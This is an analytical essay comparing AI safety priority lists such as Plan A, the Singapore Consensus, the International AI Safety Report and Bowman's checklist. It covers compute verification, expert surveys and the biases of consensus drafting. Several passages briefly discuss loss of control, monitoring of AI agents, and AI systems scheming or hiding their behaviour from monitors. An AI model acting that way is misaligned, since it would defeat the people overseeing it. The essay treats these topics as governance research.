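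Forethought itself is working on AI character evaluation and on space governance, for which it has a six-month fellowship with three full-time scholars. It is less confident about space than about the other projects, because space may not matter until late in an explosion of AI capabilities. Others on the staff also disagree somewhat with which projects were chosen and how they were ordered. The projects are mostly separate, so a reader who finds the space institute far-fetched can still set up the character evaluator.

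### Who is supposed to do the verification

Verification appears in three of the six documents, which differ on who should be responsible for it. Plan A assigns it to the American and Chinese governments. Forethought would like someone to build AI systems that act as trusted intermediaries, inspecting one side's sensitive information and telling the other only whether that side has kept to the agreement. The Singapore Consensus asks for hardware that proves compliance, but does not name anyone to develop it, install it or decide what it should check.

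Other lists also include verification technology. One of the seven areas in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) is faster development of technology for agreements between parties that distrust each other. The items had to be cheap, or clearly beneficial, even if AI never automates AI research. Verification technology qualifies because governments can develop it without deciding whether they want a treaty.

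To find out whether anyone is doing the work, it helps to divide verification into steps.

| **Step** | **Who would have to do it** | **State of the work** |
|---|---|---|
| Design a method of checking data centres | Researchers | Published designs and studies |
| Build and test the equipment | Engineers and funders | Under way, but not ready |
| Agree on limits | US and Chinese governments | No agreement |
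| Inspect data centres and chip factories | Inspectors from both countries | Waits for an agreement |
| Respond to violations | Both governments | Waits for an agreement |

#### Designing and building the equipment

Many groups are working on the first step. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes one design, for two parties who each suspect the other of tampering with equipment. Network taps, devices that copy the data passing between machines, record what a data centre does. The operator has to commit to the records before knowing which ones inspectors will examine. The inspectors then choose some at random, repeat those calculations on separate computers, and compare the results. These computers have no outside connection, so that the operator's secrets don't leak.

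A few simple devices, separate from the powerful computers that repeat the calculations, carry out the critical security tasks, such as comparing results and controlling what information leaves. A simple device is easier to examine for tampering, and only the side that relies on it has to trust it. The two sides therefore don't need a chip that both trust, which would be hard to produce when each suspects the other's factories.

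Random checks let inspectors examine only a small share of the records. If 1% of the records are false and inspectors check 300 at random, the chance that they find at least one false record is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. They need about the same number of checks whether the data centre has a million records or a billion. If a cheat falsifies only 0.01% of the records, the same 300 checks would find a false one only about 3% of the time.

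On the second step, Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that monitoring technology for Plan A would take one to two years to get ready, and that he had recently recommended grants to organisations working on it. Private funders can therefore pay for some of the work that Plan A ultimately assigns to governments.

Some analysis also needs someone to do it. The length of the deal in Plan A depends on how quickly a hidden project could advance, and *Additional research for Plan A* says that many members of the Plan A team had different intuitions about this. The team remains substantially uncertain and thinks further work could greatly improve the analysis. Researchers outside the team could do this work without waiting for either government.

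#### Agreement and inspection

The later steps depend on governments. Campbell (*The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, September 2026) judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks. Verification could still be useful for a narrow agreement, but such an agreement would not necessarily provide the inspectors that Plan A needs.

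Existing national rules provide only part of what is missing. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes legislation and other initiatives in the EU, the US and China under which oversight bodies audit AI developers. The developers must also document and report what their systems can do. The brief adds that self-reporting does not replace external verification. A regulator that checks its own country's companies might satisfy that country's citizens, but a rival government would still have to trust the regulator.

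*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that work done before governments agree, such as research and changes in state policy, can make later agreements more likely by reducing costs and security concerns. A government might reject an agreement if checking compliance required letting foreign inspectors copy its companies' secrets, but accept it if a sealed machine could do the checking. However, Harack expects detailed rules for mobile devices containing AI, particularly weapons, to face severe political obstacles that better technology may not remove.

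*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) draws on past cooperation to examine what the two countries could verify together. Its 12 authors include Chinese and Western researchers. They have begun a discussion that governments would need to continue, but they cannot give inspectors access to data centres.

Bowman's checklist has a similar gap, which Bowman states openly. A company needs someone independent to judge its evidence that a model is safe. Bowman calls the lack of widely respected organisations that could do this the most urgent safety issue that Anthropic "can't directly address", because a judge set up by Anthropic would have a conflict of interest. This is more useful to a funder than listing "independent assessment" as a priority, because it shows that someone other than the company must start the organisation.

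### Why repeated items are weak confirmation

Verification, evaluations and resilience appear on list after list, but the joint documents share sources and contributors. The overlap between the 2026 editions of the Singapore Consensus and the Safety Report is especially large:

- Four of the 14 members of the 2026 Singapore steering committee also had senior roles on the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio as chair and Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin as senior advisers.
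- Three of the seven Singapore writing coordinators had worked on the report, two as members of its writing group and one, Sören Mindermann, as an adviser to the chair.
- Ben Bucknall led a chapter of the report and contributed to the Singapore text, which cites work by Bucknall and colleagues for its central idea that rivals can share some safety research at little cost.

The overlap extends to outside work on verification. Mindermann and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh both co-wrote the paper by Shih and colleagues. Ó hÉigeartaigh also advised on the 2024 survey and informally reviewed the 2026 Safety Report. Eli Lifland, a co-author of Plan A, informally reviewed the report too. The field is small and organisers naturally invite people who know the subject, so none of this is improper.

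An example shows how much the overlap can weaken the evidence. Suppose each list includes 70% of the topics that deserve to be priorities and 30% of those that don't. Seeing a topic on one list then multiplies the odds that it deserves to be there by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. If three groups worked independently, seeing it on all three lists would multiply the odds by (0.7/0.3)³, or about 13. If the second and third groups copied the first, seeing it on all three would still multiply the odds by only about 2.3.

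The real documents are somewhere in between. The Singapore participants could object to an item that came from the Safety Report, so its survival is some evidence for it. Agreement between the Singapore Consensus and Plan A on the need for verification is probably better evidence, since one group started from existing research proposals and the other from an outcome. But both groups had read many of the same people, so their agreement isn't fully independent.

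The Safety Report, published in February 2026, has no section on AI character or concentration of power, although at least two of its writers, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, worked at Forethought. Forethought's own list, published the next month, puts AI character at the top and describes concentration of power as a major risk. Inviting more people like Davidson and Hadshar would not have filled these gaps unless the chair and the writers had also widened the report's scope.

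## Whether agreement on a text hides disagreement about priorities

A joint document can include a topic even though its contributors disagree sharply about how much that topic matters. If readers cannot see the disagreement, they may mistake agreement on a text for agreement about priorities. The argument that joint drafting has this effect rests on three premises:

1. The contributors disagree about what matters most.
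2. The drafting procedure lets in items that nobody strongly opposes, and softens or drops contested ones.
3. The published text does not show which items were contested or how the drafters weighed them.

The first and third premises are enough to produce hidden disagreement. The second biases the error, because readers of such a text would tend to overrate whatever is uncontroversial. A premise can also hold for one document but not another.

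### How far experts disagree about what matters most

None of the joint documents records how its contributors would rank the items. The nearest substitute is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), conducted for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It asked researchers to score 105 areas of technical research in 20 categories. The initial list came mainly from Anwar's 2024 survey and left out policy and governance. Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 answered between December 2024 and March 2025. About half of those who gave their background worked in academia, and only one worked in government.

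The respondents chose categories they knew and scored the areas in them from 1 to 5 on two statements. The importance statement was that solving an area's core problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to get a measure they call promise, with a maximum of 25.

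| **Rank** | **Research area** | **Importance (raters)** | **Tractability (raters)** | **Promise** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests of whether models deceive, scheme, manipulate people or recognise their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
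| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 74 | Why very large models can generalise well (double descent) | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) | 6.67 |
| 75 | Why training favours some solutions over others | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
| 76 | How a model's error varies with its parameters | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

Evaluation and monitoring dominate the top of the ranking, and the theory of machine learning is at the bottom. But few people scored any one area. The respondents made 546 assessments in all, about five per area. Only three people scored the importance of the top area, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, it would have fallen to third place, and if one had given it a 3, to sixth.

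The ranking has only 76 places because 29 areas received too few scores. Everything under fairness, ethics, privacy and accountability is missing, including methods for preventing concentration of power. Most respondents were specialists in machine learning or computer science and skipped areas they did not know, so the omissions should not be read as a judgement that these areas matter less.

The order also depends on the budget. Access control, which limits who and what can reach a model, scored 4.75 for importance, the same as tests for deception. It scored only 2.75 for tractability, because the respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much. A government with a billion dollars might reasonably rank access control near the top. Some apparent disagreement about priorities may come from people assuming different budgets.

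#### Where the respondents diverged

O'Brien and colleagues also measured how much respondents' scores varied. Respondents agreed most about ways to find out whether AI is dangerous and least about several ways to make it safe.

Sixteen people, more than for any other area, scored work on detecting abilities that a model has but does not show in tests. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically are from their average, was only about 0.6 for importance and 0.4 for tractability. Twelve people scored AI architectures that researchers could formally verify to be safe, with standard deviations of about 1.6 for importance and 1.7 for tractability. Six scores of 5 and six scores of 2 would give about the same spread.

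Interpretability shows the same contrast. The respondents largely agreed that it was worth checking whether interpretability methods work, but they disagreed about the importance of feature and circuit analysis, which tries to explain a model through its internal parts. Seven of them scored it, and their importance scores had a standard deviation of about 1.7. Hardware for monitoring and verification, which both Plan A and the Singapore Consensus call for, was also among the ten areas with the most disagreement.

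An area can have a high average score even when respondents disagree about it. One respondent worried that forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area, would help developers build more capable models and so offset the gain in safety. Respondents wanted more funding for monitoring AI agents, but warned that it overlaps with ordinary surveillance and thought funders should favour forms outside direct government control. A funder could not learn of these reservations from the score of 19.70 alone.

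The survey is good evidence that people who know an area can disagree about its value. It is weaker evidence about how people's priorities differ, since someone who scored only interpretability never had to compare it with data centre security. The overall ranking may partly reflect how optimistic people in each field are.

#### Why agreement that an item is good says little about its rank

Surveys can also make experts look united. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI published a survey of 51 experts on 50 practices that leading AI companies might adopt. Nearly all the practices won majority support, and five were each supported by 98% of respondents: risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, audits by third parties, restrictions on how people use a model, and red teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

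That was useful to know in 2023, when companies were still deciding what responsible development involved. But it would not have helped a company that had the resources for only one of the five. Suppose ten experts all support audits and red teaming. A yes-or-no question about each practice would show 100% support for both, whether all ten would start with audits or five would start with each.

O'Brien and colleagues based parts of their method on the 2023 survey but asked about 105 areas in a way that let them be ranked. Of their 53 respondents, 52 scored at least one area 4 or higher for both importance and tractability. Nearly everyone therefore saw something worth funding, but they may not have agreed on which areas.

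The 2026 Singapore Consensus reports "a high level of expert agreement on research priorities", though Bengio and colleagues do not describe a vote. Two of its three critical priorities, on misuse and on AI systems that resist oversight, overlap with tests near the top of the survey's ranking. This suggests some real agreement about what is urgent, although the drafters and the survey team both drew on Anwar's list of topics. The survey is much weaker evidence that experts agree about remedies.

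The list of contributors to the Singapore text also suggests that agreement on a text can hide disagreement about priorities. It includes an employee of ControlAI, which wants superintelligence banned, and employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, which compete to build the most capable models. They took part as individuals, and some company staff may privately favour a ban. But the contributors probably don't all agree about what the world most needs to do, and are much more likely to all agree that tests of hacking ability should be harder.

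### What happens to contested items

A well-known example of a consensus text leaving out a contested item comes from climate science. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, projected that the sea would rise by 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100. Its 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The top of the range had fallen by almost 30 centimetres, which made the outlook seem better.

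Part of the reason was that the 2007 range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea. Scientists had recently seen some glaciers speed up, but their models could not reproduce this well, and they disagreed about how much it would add to sea level. Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues criticised the omission in "The Limits of Consensus", published in *Science* in September 2007. They argued that consensus had been valuable while governments still doubted the basic science, but that once governments accepted it, they needed to hear more about extreme possibilities, which a search for consensus tends to leave out or play down.

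Susan Solomon, co-chair of the group responsible for the 2007 report, and several colleagues defended it in the same journal a few months later. The IPCC's summary supports their defence. Its authors had written that they left faster ice flow out of the range because published research gave no basis for an estimate. They had added that such flow might raise the upper figures by 10 to 20 centimetres, and that they could not rule out more. They had also noted that the 2001 range would have been similar had its authors treated uncertainty the same way, so most of the apparent good news came from a change of method.

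The two sides disagreed about why the ice was missing. If the authors left it out because they could not agree on a number, the pursuit of consensus was to blame. If they left it out because there was too little published work, a single careful author might have done the same. Either way, someone who read the whole summary learned about the gap, while someone who saw only "18 to 59 centimetres" did not. (The next full report, in 2013, included some of the faster ice flow and gave a range of 26 to 82 centimetres for the last two decades of the century.)

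Anwar and colleagues made a similar choice. They deliberately preferred non-speculative challenges that few people dispute, so the second premise is true of their survey.

#### Doubtful research gets in more easily than contested policy

The Singapore Consensus fits the second premise less well, because it evidently doesn't exclude research over doubts about whether it will succeed. Its drafters include unlearning among the most urgent research in two of their seven policy areas, although unlearning was part of an area that came 67th of 76 in the ranking by O'Brien and colleagues, with an average of 3 for both importance and tractability. Only four or five people scored that area, and the research has moved on since. The drafters also kept verification hardware, about which the survey's respondents disagreed strongly.

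A procedure based on the absence of objections filters out proposals that experts think harmful much more effectively than ones they think useless. An expert who thinks unlearning will achieve little has little to gain by arguing with colleagues to remove it from a long list, while one who thinks a treaty would hand the lead in AI to a rival country has a strong reason to resist a call for one.

Contested matters can also stay in a text in milder wording. The Singapore drafters ask for research on "defining clear, operationalizable red lines" for AI that undermines human control, but they do not propose a line. They also write that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt good safety practices. Someone who wants companies to face large fines and someone who wants them to publish more information can both agree with that. Bengio and colleagues may have chosen such wording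 to avoid a dispute, or because policy was outside their scope. Only earlier drafts and the comments on them could show which explanation is right.

The second premise is mostly false for the International AI Safety Report. Its chair can include a subject without every adviser's agreement, and the 2026 edition has a long section on loss of control, perhaps the most disputed risk in the field.

Governments limited the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to non-military matters in the General Assembly resolution that created it. The panel's first findings, published in July 2026 in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, therefore leave out autonomous weapons, whatever the panel's members think of them.

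### Whether readers can see the disagreement

The UN panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disagreements as well as consensus. It has 40 members from every region of the world, who serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026).

A week after the UN Scientific Panel on AI released its preliminary report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden accused the panel of presenting a "smoothed broad consensus" (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, 2026). They argued that forty experts from different disciplines and regions are bound to disagree, and that a scientific panel is valuable because it can show what they disagree about. They also asked how the panel decides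 what to print when its members cannot agree.

The critics' main evidence is the United Nations panel's disclaimer, which they quote as "no member endorses every point". The panel actually wrote that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The misquotation implies that each of the 40 members rejects something in the report, while the actual wording would be true even if all of them accepted everything. The disclaimer is still open to criticism, because neither version helps a reader find a disputed point.

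The UN AI Advisory Body's earlier report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, has almost the same disclaimer, though it calls its text a "majority consensus" instead of a broad one. Virginia Dignum, one of the critics, sat on that body, as the article discloses. Her criticism may still be consistent with that role, since the advisory body was asked to analyse the subject and make recommendations, while the panel has an explicit duty to record disagreement.

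#### What the UN panel disclosed

The criticism is too sweeping, because the United Nations panel reports some disagreements openly. It cites economic forecasts that differ by a factor of ten. At the low end, AI raises productivity by less than 1% over a decade. Intermediate forecasts have it adding 5 to 7% to economic output. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply. The panel attributes the differences to assumptions about how fast firms adopt AI and how much new work it creates. It lists productivity and employment among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. It also notes that experts dispute whether AI interfered in some recent elections.

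The UN text's treatment of early evidence on jobs gives the critics better support. The panel contrasts a relative fall of about 15% in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI with effects near zero in Denmark. It takes this as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. But the American figure covers only young workers in particular occupations. The 2026 Safety Report (Bengio et al.) describes a study of overall employment in each country, and neither found an effect. The contrast may therefore have as much to do with age as with institutions, but the UN text gives only the institutional explanation.

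The clearest case is loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it, or can do so only at extreme cost. The UN panel writes that this risk "grows significantly" as systems get more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot adequately manage it. It mentions no expert who doubts this. Five months earlier, the Safety Report had described experts as deeply divided on the same question. Bengio led the work on both documents, and two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, had been senior advisers to the Safety Report, so the panel had easy access to the opposing view. The panel cites the Safety Report where it introduces loss of control as a risk, but readers have to follow that reference to learn that experts disagree.

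Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel gives frontier AI and catastrophic risk more prominence than the everyday harms of existing systems. That is debatable, since most of the eight headings in the panel's summary of the evidence concern matters such as unequal access, neglected languages, false information and human rights. They have a stronger case when they ask how the panel chose its emphasis. The panel writes only that it focuses on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, and does not explain how it picked them or say who disagreed.

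#### How the Safety Report states disagreement

Readers of the International AI Safety Report can see much more of the disagreement. When the first version came out in 2024, the UK government said the report highlighted areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent", and later versions have continued to do so.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is and how bad it could be. Some experts think it could end in human extinction, while others consider such outcomes implausible because they expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues then divide the question into three things an AI system would need: the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and an opportunity to do so.

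Separating ability from tendency helps a reader work out what evidence would change someone's mind. A sceptic who relies on monitoring should worry about evidence that models are able to hide their behaviour from monitors. A sceptic who thinks AI systems will have no reason to resist people can wait for evidence of tendency, such as models hiding their behaviour without anyone telling them to.

Bengio and colleagues treat employment similarly. Some economists expect new jobs to replace those that AI eliminates, while others expect large falls in employment and wages. Bengio and colleagues attribute this disagreement partly to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people and whether new kinds of work will appear.

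These passages describe disagreement among experts in general. They do not show which of the report's own contributors take which side, or how many experts hold each view, since "some" and "others" could mean an even split or nearly everyone and a handful. The writers add that the contributors "differ on some points" but share the belief that constructive and transparent scientific discussion of AI is necessary, which is a small area of agreement.

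The writers also don't infer a disagreement about priorities from the disagreement about risk, so readers have to do that themselves. Someone who thinks loss of control is impossible will presumably put research on preventing it near the bottom of any list, while someone who thinks loss of control could kill everyone will put that research near the top.

The Singapore drafters give readers less information. For each policy area, Bengio and colleagues list the research that "experts judge most urgent", without saying how many experts, or whether others preferred something else. They do admit in their companion report that some of the evidence is weak, but everyone can agree on that, so the admission doesn't show whether anyone disagreed about priorities.

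### Which premises hold for which document

| | **Contributors disagree about what matters most** | **Procedure favours uncontested items** | **Readers cannot see what was contested** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anwar and colleagues** | Probably, but with little direct evidence | Yes, by design | Partly: the authors describe what they left out, but not where they differed |
| **2026 Safety Report** | Very likely | Mostly not | No for the size of risks, yes for contributors' own priorities |
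| **2026 Singapore Consensus** | Very likely | Partly: doubtful research gets in, but contested policy mostly stays out | Yes |
| **UN panel's preliminary report** | Very likely | Unclear, because the panel does not explain how it settles disputes | No for economic forecasts, yes for loss of control |

The whole argument comes closest to succeeding against the Singapore Consensus. It largely fails against the Safety Report, though partly because that report has no list of priorities for contributors to disagree about.

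### The value of a text that rivals can sign

Defenders of joint drafting can accept much of this and still prefer the result to a ranking. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), drawing on experience with problems such as climate change, called a shared, science-based picture of reality "an important first step toward collective action". According to the paper, authorship did not imply agreement with every point in it. On this view, a joint document is partly a diplomatic tool, and its usefulness depends on who is willing to sign it.

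The Singapore Consensus has contributors from rival American and Chinese companies and from government bodies in several countries. Suppose an American official is considering a joint project with China on reporting serious incidents, but suspects the idea is a trick to slow American companies down. This is less plausible if the official knows that specialists from both countries and from competing firms accept incident reporting as a priority, even if the official doesn't know how high they would rank it.

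A ranking could make such a text harder to agree on. If verification hardware were first on the list, some participants might fear that governments would use the document to justify inspections or new controls on chips. In an unranked list, they can treat the hardware as one useful line of research among many. A ranking would also require people to agree that their own concern matters less than someone else's, which they can avoid when the seven policy areas are unranked.

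It is hard to know how many signatories a document would lose by ranking its priorities. The 2026 Singapore drafters singled out three critical priorities and still had more than 100 contributors, so some ordering is possible. But leaving out a ranking evidently does not guarantee that everyone will sign, since the United States declined to back the 2026 Safety Report, which contains no ranking or policy recommendations.

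The defence is also stronger for some uses than for others. Bengio and colleagues hope the Singapore Consensus will encourage rivals to share information, and an unordered list may serve that purpose well. They also hope it will inform research funding, but a funder who can't pay for everything has to put some items ahead of others. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither Anwar's survey nor the 2025 editions of the Singapore Consensus and the Safety Report rank research directions. They warn that without such guidance, money and attention may go to the most visible laboratories and the dominant approaches, crowding out less publicised work that would achieve more.

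## What small teams miss and how their lists are corrected

A small team can call something essential without first persuading a hundred colleagues, but it loses the safeguard of needing outsiders to approve its assumptions. A mistaken belief usually removes only an item or two from a priority list. An early mistake in the reasoning behind a requirement list can remove a whole branch of steps, and team members who all share the mistake will not notice that anything is missing.

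A reader of a follow-up post by the AI Futures Project objected that its forecasts assume AI will keep using the same basic kind of computing. If that assumption is wrong, inspectors may have to track equipment other than today's chips. A team that works backward from a world running on today's chips would miss that requirement.

Readers have found other gaps in Plan A, in Bowman's checklist and in Hobbhahn's plan, mostly by commenting online after publication.

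### Security and philosophy in Bowman's checklist

Bowman wanted Anthropic to protect its first human-level systems against all but the most sophisticated attacks by governments, and to finish protecting against the most capable governments before AI became broadly superhuman. One commenter thought the second deadline was too late. They argued that a rival government would have strong reason to try to steal AI once it made the people who improve AI more than five times as productive, so the strongest security had to be ready by then. The commenter considered this the most important thing to work on if powerful AI was coming soon.

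The commenter suspected that the burden on the company explained the later deadline. Bowman had written that the lower standard was roughly the most the company could manage without heavily interfering with its own work. Such interference is a good reason for a company to hesitate, but it doesn't affect how hard a foreign government will try.

The same commenter questioned one of Bowman's largest requirements, a nearly perfect method for aligning AI much more capable than people, because developers need it only if they build such AI. The commenter would prefer that the US government and its allies stop anyone from building it for perhaps five years or more after human-level AI arrives, and use the human-level systems to work out what to do next. Another reader doubted that the US government could enforce this worldwide. Bowman had listed preparations for the company to pause, but none to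 help governments impose a pause on everyone.

Bowman defined alignment narrowly, as developers being able to steer their systems. He hoped to take the definition of harmless behaviour from an outside consensus and to leave the biggest decisions to institutions with the legitimacy and wisdom to make them. A commenter asked why anyone should expect those institutions to be wise enough, or the people steering the AI to be good. The commenter also complained that Bowman had apparently not considered how developers could help, for instance by making AI better at philosophy.

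That last complaint is a little unfair, since one of Bowman's later goals is to offer AI tools for forecasting, building consensus and making important decisions. But he wanted them offered just before AI becomes broadly superhuman, which would leave institutions little time to learn to use them.

Bowman may not have seen much of this. The person who posted the checklist to the forum warned that Bowman was travelling and might not have time to reply.

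### The government's part in Hobbhahn's plan

Hobbhahn expected the US government to help protect the leading AI project from attack. One commenter pointed out that his plan otherwise left nearly everything to companies and researchers, on the assumption that governments would not react in time. The commenter found this assumption plausible but noted that it left out work to make the government more likely to act and to make its actions more useful if it did. If everyone who shared the assumption planned this way, they would help make it true.

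The commenter also thought it unwise to be confident about what governments would do. Congress passed the Patriot Act soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and few people had foreseen how much attention ChatGPT would attract in Washington. Hobbhahn replied that he would love to see someone write a similar plan that relied mainly on government. He had found that writing his own helped him set priorities.

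By July 2026 the assumption looked weaker. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz wrote that the US government's response to Anthropic's Mythos model would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier. Governments may still act too late, but people who had prepared actions for them to take would have been in a better position when governments started paying attention.

Another reader objected to how strongly Hobbhahn had worded his requirements. Hobbhahn had written that any plan without the first layer, which included a second line of defence, would very likely end in catastrophe. Taken literally, this meant that a company that could read its model's reasoning and monitored it for bad behaviour, but had no second line of defence, would very likely fail catastrophically. The reader could not see how anyone could believe that and still expect the full plan to work.

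### Three objections to Plan A

#### More efficient algorithms

Plan A controls chips much more tightly than ideas. The commenter who wanted to restrict advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances feared that someone would publish a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. Controlling the world's large data centres would then achieve little.

In a reply under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one author said such restrictions would have some benefits but would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and companies' arguments that their systems are safe. Another commenter asked what would happen if only the American and Chinese governments knew the efficient method, since each could then use it without the other finding out. The first commenter thought this would still very probably lead to human extinction within three years,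 and valued secrecy mainly because it would delay the discovery.

One reply under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* gave a more basic reason for worrying less: sudden breakthroughs that need far less computing power than the leading systems have been rare. The writer would worry more if Plan A seemed likely to increase the effort going into finding them. But the authors expect publication to slow the search for better algorithms, because a company has less reason to pay for research that its rivals can copy at once.

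A reader who doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress wrote a short story about it, in effect applying the team's own scenario scrutiny to its plan. In the story, an Indian company publishes a paper on a dataset that makes its AI smoother to use, and the Indian regulator approves. Academics begin to suspect that the AI has also become smarter and that the paper leaves out important details. The American agency that should object has only 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because an offshore computing cluster is harming fish. By the time the agency makes any progress with the Indian regulator, European and American companies have probably copied the method. A month later there are signs that the method makes models more inclined to scheme, and the President has to persuade other world leaders to give it up.

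The reader concluded that governments could at most halve the pace of progress this way, and trusted them more to control physical things such as chips and factories. Like Plan A, the story is not a forecast, but it shows a requirement that is easy to miss. A regulator must be able to recognise an important discovery before other companies copy it.

#### Publishing all research

Other commenters thought the publication rule might be a mistake. Someone could use newly published techniques to improve open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and inspectors could not recall those models. The rule would also be harder to undo than secrecy, because a government cannot make published research secret again. One commenter argued that people this uncertain should prefer policies they can amend.

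A researcher at the AI evaluator METR defended the rule on the blog Planned Obsolescence by describing the experience of working without it. METR spent months preparing a public report on the risk that companies could lose control of their AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part, but METR had to justify in advance why each piece of information it wanted to publish was relevant. It could ask about specific dangers, but it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail and then follow up on anything surprising. A friend compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of unlocked doors.

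The companies could also remove information before publication, so for months only a few people at METR could discuss all of it. When they talked to other experts, many new considerations came up. Under Plan A, outsiders could look for problems that nobody had thought to ask about, and rival companies could point out violations as they happened.

The researcher acknowledges that the rule would nearly wipe out some extremely valuable intellectual property and cause the US to lose much of its lead over China. A weaker system based on outside auditors is therefore more likely. It would also avoid some of the danger of publishing everything, because auditors could examine a technique without making it public. But a few auditors would notice less than thousands of researchers, including some at competitors.

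#### The people who have to decide

Plan A describes in detail how governments would find out what AI companies are doing, but says much less about how they would settle disagreements over it. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* discusses an example from the scenario, in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, while American regulators want to ban it. The US President and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

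The essay argues that an agreement is normally supposed to replace this sort of contest with rules, as the World Trade Organization does for trade disputes. Governments might refuse to put their economies at each other's mercy unless they knew what would happen before anyone destroyed a data centre. The nuclear comparison is also weaker than it looks, because radar can show that a country has launched missiles, while warnings about AI would come from experts who often disagree.

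The AI Futures Project replied that its members had debated how much structure to propose and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone suggested one. It argued that even a loose deal would be much better than the present race. That may well be true, but it does not answer the objection that governments might refuse to sign a loose deal.

The essay's author also objected to the scenario's ban on new advanced open-weight models and its tight limits on AI services that keep no record of what customers ask. The team replied that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban and with far more of these private services, although readers of the scenario could easily have taken both restrictions for requirements.

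Algorism, a project that promotes a code of conduct for people and AI systems, makes a related criticism in an essay written with help from several AI systems. It argues that inspections produce evidence, but someone still has to decide whether a strange reading is an accounting error or a secret project. The essay points out that in Plan A's own appendix on failure, the monitoring mostly works and people explain the warnings away. Regulators defer too much to companies, officials approve systems whose risks they underestimate, and a leader decides it is time to race ahead.

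Algorism proposes that decision-makers adopt six commitments, such as telling the truth even when it hurts them. But an official who ignores an alarm seems unlikely to keep such a promise. Algorism's diagnosis is much better than its remedy, and it agrees with the authors' view that the most likely failure is a regulator approving a dangerous AI.

### How far Plan A shows its own doubts

Unlike Bowman and Hobbhahn, the AI Futures Project wrote out alternatives to its plan. In Plans B, C, D and S, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election as it does in Plan A, but the US government then takes a different course. The AI Futures Project says that even in Plan A the effort succeeds "only in the nick of time", and it wrote separate branches in which China cheats and a regulator accepts a faulty safety case.

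The alternatives did not get the same scrutiny. One author told a commenter that these shorter scenarios were written in less detail and that some had no definite outcome. A reader soon found a problem in Plan S, which seems to let chip research and factory construction continue while AI research stops. If the shutdown collapsed, companies would have far more computing power than when it began, and AI could advance much faster than if nobody had stopped. The reader suggested reducing the number of chips and banning research into more efficient ones. Comparing Plan A with a Plan S that lacks this fix makes Plan A look better than it should.

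Readers also had trouble telling which events the authors recommend and which they only expect. Richard Ngo, who had helped critique and improve the scenario before its release, called this problem "selective optimism". Ngo would have preferred a slower handover to AI than the scenario's, and according to Mowshowitz, so would the authors. Larsen responded by pointing to a supplement that separates the hopes from the predictions, but many readers will never open it.

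Small teams can also leave out contested subjects. A commenter asked why Plan S, which might last for decades, does not include efforts to raise human intelligence. The author who replied doubted that this mattered as much as some readers thought. The author also admitted some reluctance because the subject would "raise a lot of hackles", even though nobody outside the team could have vetoed it.

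Bowman wrote that most people at Anthropic would disagree with at least a few of his major points, but he did not say which ones, so readers learn about as little about the disagreement as they do from the disclaimers in the joint documents.

### The checklist after two years

Bowman listed 25 goals in September 2024. Public evidence from 2026 bears on several of them.

Anthropic met the first goal, staying close to the frontier. A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement counted Anthropic and OpenAI as the two frontier companies, and Anthropic's Mythos model prompted the US government to respond.

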